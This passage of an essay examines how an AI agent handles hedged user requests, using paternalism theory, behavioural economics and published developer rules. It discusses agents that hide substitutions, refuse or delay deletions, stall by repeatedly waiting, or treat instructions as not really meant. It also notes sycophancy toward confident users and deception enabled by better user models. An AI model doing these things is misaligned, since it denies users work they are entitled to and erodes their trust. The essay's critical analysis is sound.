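Feinberg also limits temporary intervention to the time it takes to find out whether the person understands, and with a user who is online that may take only one message. A soft paternalist can therefore accept the month-long renaming in the payments example only if the user knows about it and can end it by saying so. If the agent keeps the table for the full month after the user has read the warning and said "delete it now", it is practising hard paternalism.

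An agent's refusal to delete the table interferes less than it appears to when the user can easily delete it without help, because declining to help doesn't stop the user from acting. But many people use agents because they don't know the commands, and for them a refusal may prevent the deletion.

Substitution is the most troubling response if the agent hides it. A user who reads "Done" has no reason to object, and experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can overlook a swap and even defend it afterwards. If the agent discloses the substitution immediately and the user can reverse it, substituting is much closer to doing part of the task.

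Consent can remove the problem. If a user has told the agent, "When I sound unsure about deleting something, wait a day," the delay follows their own instruction. They might still be annoyed by the delay when they are next in a hurry. The agent then has to choose between the rule the user wrote when calm and what they want now, so it needs some view about which of the two should count as the user's decision.

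### Is there a true preference underneath?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that some paternalism is compatible with freedom of choice. A cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter, and whatever is there will sell better. They thought the manager should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", and leave every dish available. In their early papers, a good choice was roughly one people would make with complete information, unlimited ability to think it through and complete self-control.

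An agent following this approach would estimate what a fully informed user would want and make that the default. It might rename the payments table and add, "Reply 'delete' to remove it now." A doubtful user presumably has less to lose from a default they didn't choose, because they had no strong view. The weak point is the word "judged", because people's judgements change over time. A user might approve of the archive when they see the warning, resent it when the storage bill arrives, and be grateful a year later. An agent that can choose which of these judgements to count can justify almost anything, much as an agent could convert Bob to conspiracy theories and then cite his satisfaction as justification.

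Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a way to assess people's welfare that does not depend on a hidden true preference. They look at what a person chooses under many different conditions, including different ways of presenting the same options, and define a relation P*:

x P* y if, whenever x and y are both available, the person never chooses y

If a person never chooses y when x is available, the criterion counts x as better for that person than y. If the person's choice between x and y depends on how the options are presented, the criterion doesn't rank them. This could happen if an agent asked a user about the payments table in two different ways.

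| How the agent puts the question | Delete or archive? | Archive or keep? | Delete or keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What would reduce the clutter?" | Delete | Archive | Delete |
| "What would protect the refund history?" | Archive | Archive | Keep |

Under both wordings, the user prefers archiving the table to keeping it, so the agent can rule out keeping it. The user's choice between deleting and archiving depends on the wording. An agent following Bernheim and Rangel would present both options and let the user decide, without claiming to know which one they really want.

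The criterion needs varied evidence to work. An agent that had asked only about clutter would conclude that this user clearly prefers deletion, because the answers would not conflict. Bernheim and Rangel also allow analysts to discard choices that people make while misreading the situation. Their example is an American in London who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right, which doesn't show that he wants to be hit. An agent could similarly discount a request from a user who mistakenly believed that nothing used the table. But whoever decides which choices to discard has some of the power that the criterion was meant to remove.

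Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) attacked the idea of a true preference. In their view, many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a shell of faulty psychology, and try to work out what the inner agent would choose without the shell. They saw no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. A diner might pick cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Better information, attention and self-control needn't settle which one the diner prefers. The diner may just like whichever catches their eye, which isn't an error that better reasoning would correct.

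The evidence that people construct their preferences gives this critique some support. People's choices between bets often conflict with the prices they put on those bets, and neither clearly shows their true preference. If Infante and colleagues are right, an agent that tells an undecided user what they "really" want is supplying a preference rather than finding one. Sugden argues elsewhere that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. An agent that respects this interest would keep options open and carry out the request the user actually makes.

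Under all three positions, the agent should tell the user about the monthly report, because correcting a factual mistake doesn't require a theory of inner selves. The positions differ when the user knows everything relevant and still wavers. Thaler and Sunstein would let the agent choose a sensible default. Bernheim and Rangel would have it rule out only the options that the user consistently passes over. On Infante and colleagues' view, the agent has nothing left to work out and should either wait for the user to decide or do what they last asked.

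Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes interference that corrects people by their own standards from interference that corrects them by someone else's. A person's own standards can include those of a "true" or "ideal" self, so the dispute over inner agents matters here. An AI agent that says "you told me last month never to delete financial records" is using the user's own standard, and the user can check it. But an agent that says "a more thoughtful version of you would keep them" may only be expressing its developer's opinions about data retention.

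It is also technically hard to infer what people want from what they do, because people make mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a result by Armstrong and Mindermann on this problem. If a machine has to learn both the preferences and the mistakes from behaviour, even favouring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as that people consistently choose what they want least. A user who keeps deleting old tables may value tidiness, or may value the records and keep deleting them by mistake. Behaviour alone can't show which is true, so an agent that overrides the user has made an assumption about which of their actions are errors.

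### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their roles instead of trying to match a person's preferences. They argue that matching preferences makes sense only if those preferences are complete, unchanging, and independent of context and other people. The people affected by a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. A narrow tool would follow the standards of its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

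Many professions already have rules that can help an agent handle tentative requests. A surgeon doesn't operate on a "maybe", however confident the patient sounds on other subjects, because surgery requires explicit consent. A careful database administrator takes a backup before deleting anything, whether the manager asking is decisive or anxious. Neither rule requires a judgement about anyone's state of mind. Such rules also make the agent predictable, and a user can object to a rule about backups more easily than to an agent's private opinion of how certain they are.

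But roles don't remove the need to judge confidence. When a manager says "maybe cancel Thursday's lunch", a good human assistant relies on years of knowing how that manager talks, and most people would think less of an assistant who didn't. The norms for such cases are also vague, and nobody has negotiated them for software that can delete a company's records in a second. The approach works best for actions that professions already have formal rules for, which are often the irreversible ones. It offers much less guidance on whether to spend an hour redrafting a report that the user may not want.

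### Objections to estimating confidence

**Delaying hedged requests would put courteous people at a disadvantage.** Suppose Nadia and Owen each send an agent 100 requests, of which 90 are firm. Out of habit, Nadia writes "maybe" in 60% of her firm requests, and Owen does so in 5% of his. An agent that holds up every request containing the word would delay 54 of Nadia's firm requests and four or five of Owen's. Hedging varies with sex, status, profession and first language, so some groups would face more delays than others.

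Developers can respond by letting a hedge delay only irreversible actions. If those are one request in ten, Nadia faces about five unnecessary delays instead of 54, which is still twelve times as many as Owen. That gap will close only if the agent learns, or Nadia tells it, that her "maybe" means very little.

**People would learn to fake certainty.** If writing "maybe" leads to questions and delays, users will stop writing it. Suppose unsure users hedge in 70% of their requests and sure users in 20%. If the unsure users also cut down to 20%, the agent can no longer use hedging to tell the two groups apart, so it can't help the people it was trying to protect. Parikh found that models agreed more with users who said they had settled on an option, so some displays of certainty are already rewarded.

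People have less reason to fake certainty if admitting doubt gets them something useful, such as a second draft or a list of the programs that read a table. If the agent also accepts "just do it" as an instruction, users can skip the discussion without pretending to be sure, and the agent doesn't have to treat their impatience as evidence of certainty. Some will still exaggerate how sure they are, as they do with colleagues.

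**An agent could use the estimate as an excuse to ignore instructions.** If it disagrees with an instruction, it could conclude that the user didn't really mean it. The theory gives this some support, because a doubtful user's decisions can deserve less weight in the off-switch game. The danger is greater because nobody can easily prove the agent wrong about a user's state of mind. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for having its models follow a chain of command. If the models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

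The best safeguard is to let the agent respond to doubt about the user's confidence by adding a warning, asking a question or choosing a more reversible step, but never by doing something the user hadn't asked for. The agent could still obstruct the user by repeatedly finding reasons to wait, so it should proceed once an informed user confirms the instruction, even if it still rates them as unsure. This will lead to somewhat worse results when the agent does know better, but users can rely on it to follow an instruction they have confirmed.

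**People are entitled to act while unsure.** Someone with serious doubts about a job offer may be right to accept it at the deadline. Participants in Enke and Graeber's experiments had some doubt about most of their decisions, so an agent that waited for people to be certain would rarely act. Acting can also be the only way to resolve the doubt. A user who doesn't know whether they will like long reports can reasonably ask for them to find out.

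This objection is right that the agent should estimate whether the user has made a decision. People can decide while still doubting that their choice is best. A user who says "I'm torn, but go with the second design" is doubtful but has clearly decided, so a good agent would start on the second design. It might also keep the first one, which takes no effort and doesn't question the decision. Remarks like "I suppose we could go with the second design" are harder because the user may or may not have decided.

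**Profiling someone's confidence is itself an intrusion.** To judge how sure someone is, an agent might record their hesitations, reversals and late-night messages. An employer could use that record to rank staff by decisiveness, and a shop could use it to find customers who are wavering and easy to steer. Even if nobody misuses it, people may not want a machine to keep a record of their indecision.

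An agent can reduce the intrusion on privacy by estimating confidence for one request and then discarding the estimate, but then it can't learn that Nadia is just being polite. A reasonable compromise is a short note that the user can read, edit and delete, such as "Treat my 'maybe' as an instruction unless the action is irreversible." A note that users write themselves holds very little information, and the agent needn't watch them to get it. Most users won't bother to write one, so for them developers still have to choose between a cruder estimate and a longer memory.

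### Rules that developers have published

AI developers have published rules for how their systems should interpret requests. The rules cover intentions and ambiguity in some detail, but they contain much less about people who haven't made up their minds.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added principles for agents in September 2025 to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The notes compare an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope. The agent may act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" on the permitted actions and costs. It is hard to say whether a remark like "Maybe drop the old payments table" counts as implicit agreement.

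Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a model that was unsure what a user meant was to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. An agent that was unsure of a user's goals was to act cautiously, so that a misunderstanding would do as little permanent damage as possible. If the user seemed to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", it was to seek confirmation before any high-stakes action. It also had to stay within the agreed scope, even when a step outside it might seem to help the user, which ruled out most paternalistic substitutions. OpenAI also warned against asking for confirmation too often, because users might get into the habit of approving everything.

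In one of the 2025 examples, a user asks an agent, without hedging, to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the response that OpenAI approved, the agent offers to show the list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether that sounds good. A user who had thought it all through would get the same question as one who hadn't. This protects people whose doubts don't show in their wording and doesn't penalise anyone for being polite, but everyone who was sure has to answer an unnecessary question.

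These rules deal with the model's uncertainty about the user and with mistakes in what the user wrote. They would lead an agent to handle many tentative requests well, though they weren't designed to, because caution about irreversible actions also helps undecided people. They help less when the action is reversible but takes a lot of effort. In unclear cases, the model was to assume that users' goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. An average person's goals are a decent guess for someone who left out a detail, but not for someone choosing between two designs who could be happy with either.

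OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, led by "faithfulness to human intent". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. The update also adds defaults on supporting human agency. An estimate of how settled a preference is would fit naturally into the new subsection, but the privacy objection would apply there too, since memories can be used to build a profile of someone.

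In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Tentative requests are difficult cases because the right response often depends on several weak signals at once.

Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask the company's model, Claude, to attend to five things:

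- what the user is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally"
- the deeper goals behind the request
- standards the user wouldn't think to mention
- the user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview"
- the user's long-term wellbeing, without paternalism

If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it may warn them but should fix the bug their way rather than substitute its own fix. Askell and colleagues also caution Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tell it to ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity".

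Some of the constitution's other standards do depend on what a person would prefer after reflection, which may differ from what they say they want. For example, Claude should accept forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". This is close to Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves", and both standards are hard to apply to people whose reflection could go either way. The constitution calls the question of how much latitude to give users difficult. It also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which counts against an agent that asks a question every time a user hedges.

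The guidance on clarification doesn't cover users who give clear instructions before they have made up their minds. Someone might type "Drop payments_2019" while still wondering about the refund records. The instruction is clear, so Claude has no ambiguity to resolve by asking. Concern for the user's deeper goals might lead Claude to warn them, but only if it noticed that the table held refunds. The constitution's respect for autonomy favours deleting the table, but whether that is right depends on how sure the user is, which the guidance doesn't require Claude to estimate.

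Microsoft's rule *Scope services when in doubt* advises designers to have a system clarify, or offer a reduced service, when it is "uncertain about a user's goals". For example, an assistant that can place phone calls but can't tell whom to call should ask, "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" The system is supposed to base this decision on its own uncertainty. If a user says "call Bill Gardner, I suppose", the system can tell which Bill they mean, so the rule gives it no reason to check whether they want to make the call.

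### Doing what people mean

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, a more speculative source, comes closest to the idea of estimating a principal's confidence. It ranks future AI systems by how well they understand the people who instruct them. Its main example is an order to cure cancer, but the levels also apply to an order to delete the payments table.

| Level | What the system would do |
|---|---|
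| No understanding of intentions | Delete the table, unless the user thinks of each side effect and vetoes it |
| Do what you don't know I dislike | Avoid breaking other programs, because people generally dislike that |
| Do what you know I understood | Point out that the monthly report will fail, which the user doesn't seem to expect |
| Do what I know I mean | Infer that the user wants to free up storage, and suggest deleting the table's backups too |
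| Do what I don't know I mean | Notice that the user might change their mind on learning about the refund records |
| Extrapolated volition | Do what the user would have asked for if they were as smart as the system |

The fifth level detects much of what makes a request tentative, which is that the user could revise it after learning something they don't yet know. Arbital advises that the system should "Warn the user about that" and not act on its prediction of what they would have said, unless people trust its model of the user a great deal. Mill gave the officer at the risky bridge the same advice. A warning also withstands most of the objections. If the agent is wrong about Nadia, she loses a few seconds reading a sentence, and her instruction still stands.

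Infante and colleagues' critique applies most strongly to the final level. A smarter version of the user might be just as torn between tidiness and history, or might resolve the conflict in a way the actual user would reject. The hierarchy also treats new knowledge as the cause of a change of mind, so it has no level for a user who knows all the facts about the table and still goes back and forth. A warning can't help that user, because the agent has nothing new to tell them.

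Arbital also lists dangers in building better models of users. A system that predicts people accurately can deceive them more effectively if something else goes wrong. A very detailed model of a person might have moral standing, though this is a remote worry for a program that only estimates whether someone means their "maybe". The more immediate danger is that people stop checking a system's plans once it nearly always guesses correctly. Arbital warns against skipping the check when the system is right 99% of the time rather than 99.999999%. An agent that judged 1,000 requests a month with 99% accuracy would get about ten wrong, and a user who had stopped reading its messages might not find out until the refund records were gone.
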